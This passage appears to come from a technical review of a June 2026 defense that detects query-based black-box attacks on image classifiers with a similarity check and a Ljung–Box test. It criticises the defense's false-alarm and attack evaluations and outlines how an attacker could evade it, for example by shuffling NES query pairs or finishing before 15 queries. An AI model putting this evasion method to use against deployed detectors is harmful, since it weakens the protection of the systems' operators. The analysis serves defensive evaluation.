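The defense that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 combines a similarity check with a test of how the classifier's scores change over time. The first phase collects similar queries into groups. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the second phase takes the score of the class predicted for the first query and follows it through the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether each value is related to earlier ones:

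Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ ρₖ²/(n − k)

Here n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. The defense reports an attack if unrelated scores would produce a Q this large less than 2.5% of the time.

The evaluation tests false positives better than AdvQDet's did because it includes camera stills. But finding no false alarms in 100 camera sequences is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 3% per sequence. A camera that sends one picture a minute produces 29 sequences of 50 pictures a day, so at that rate it would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm each day. The scores for real video may also be correlated over time, for example as the light fades in the evening. A longer test with outdoor cameras would show how much this matters.

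The attack tests are much weaker. Lee and colleagues measured whether the full defense detects the first 50 queries of Square and four other attacks, but not how often those attacks succeed. They did not state a perturbation budget, compare several budgets or restart the attacks. Their defense took an average of 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and colleagues' ℓ∞ version of Square succeeded on half of its images within 11 queries against ResNet-50, the type of network Lee and colleagues used for ImageNet. Many Square attacks would therefore finish before a group was large enough for the second phase.

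The OARS test on 20 images per dataset, described earlier, covered only the first phase, so it provides no evidence about an attacker who tries to evade the second. It provides little evidence even about the first phase, because the same attacks also failed against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10.

NES would be a good starting point for such an attack. It queries noisy copies in opposite pairs, so if one copy raises the score by a, the next lowers it by about a. The correlation between neighboring scores is then about −0.5. For 50 queries, this correlation alone gives Q ≈ 13, well above the limit of 5.0 for a test that uses only neighboring scores.

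The attacker can remove this pattern by sending the copies for one gradient estimate in random order. NES averages the results, so their order doesn't matter and shuffling needs no extra queries. The average score would still fall from one step to the next, and the second phase might detect that trend. The attacker could make the trend harder to detect by taking smaller steps or using more copies per step, but this would make the attack longer. A tester would have to combine these changes with noise strong enough to get past the first phase, or finish before the group reaches 15 queries.
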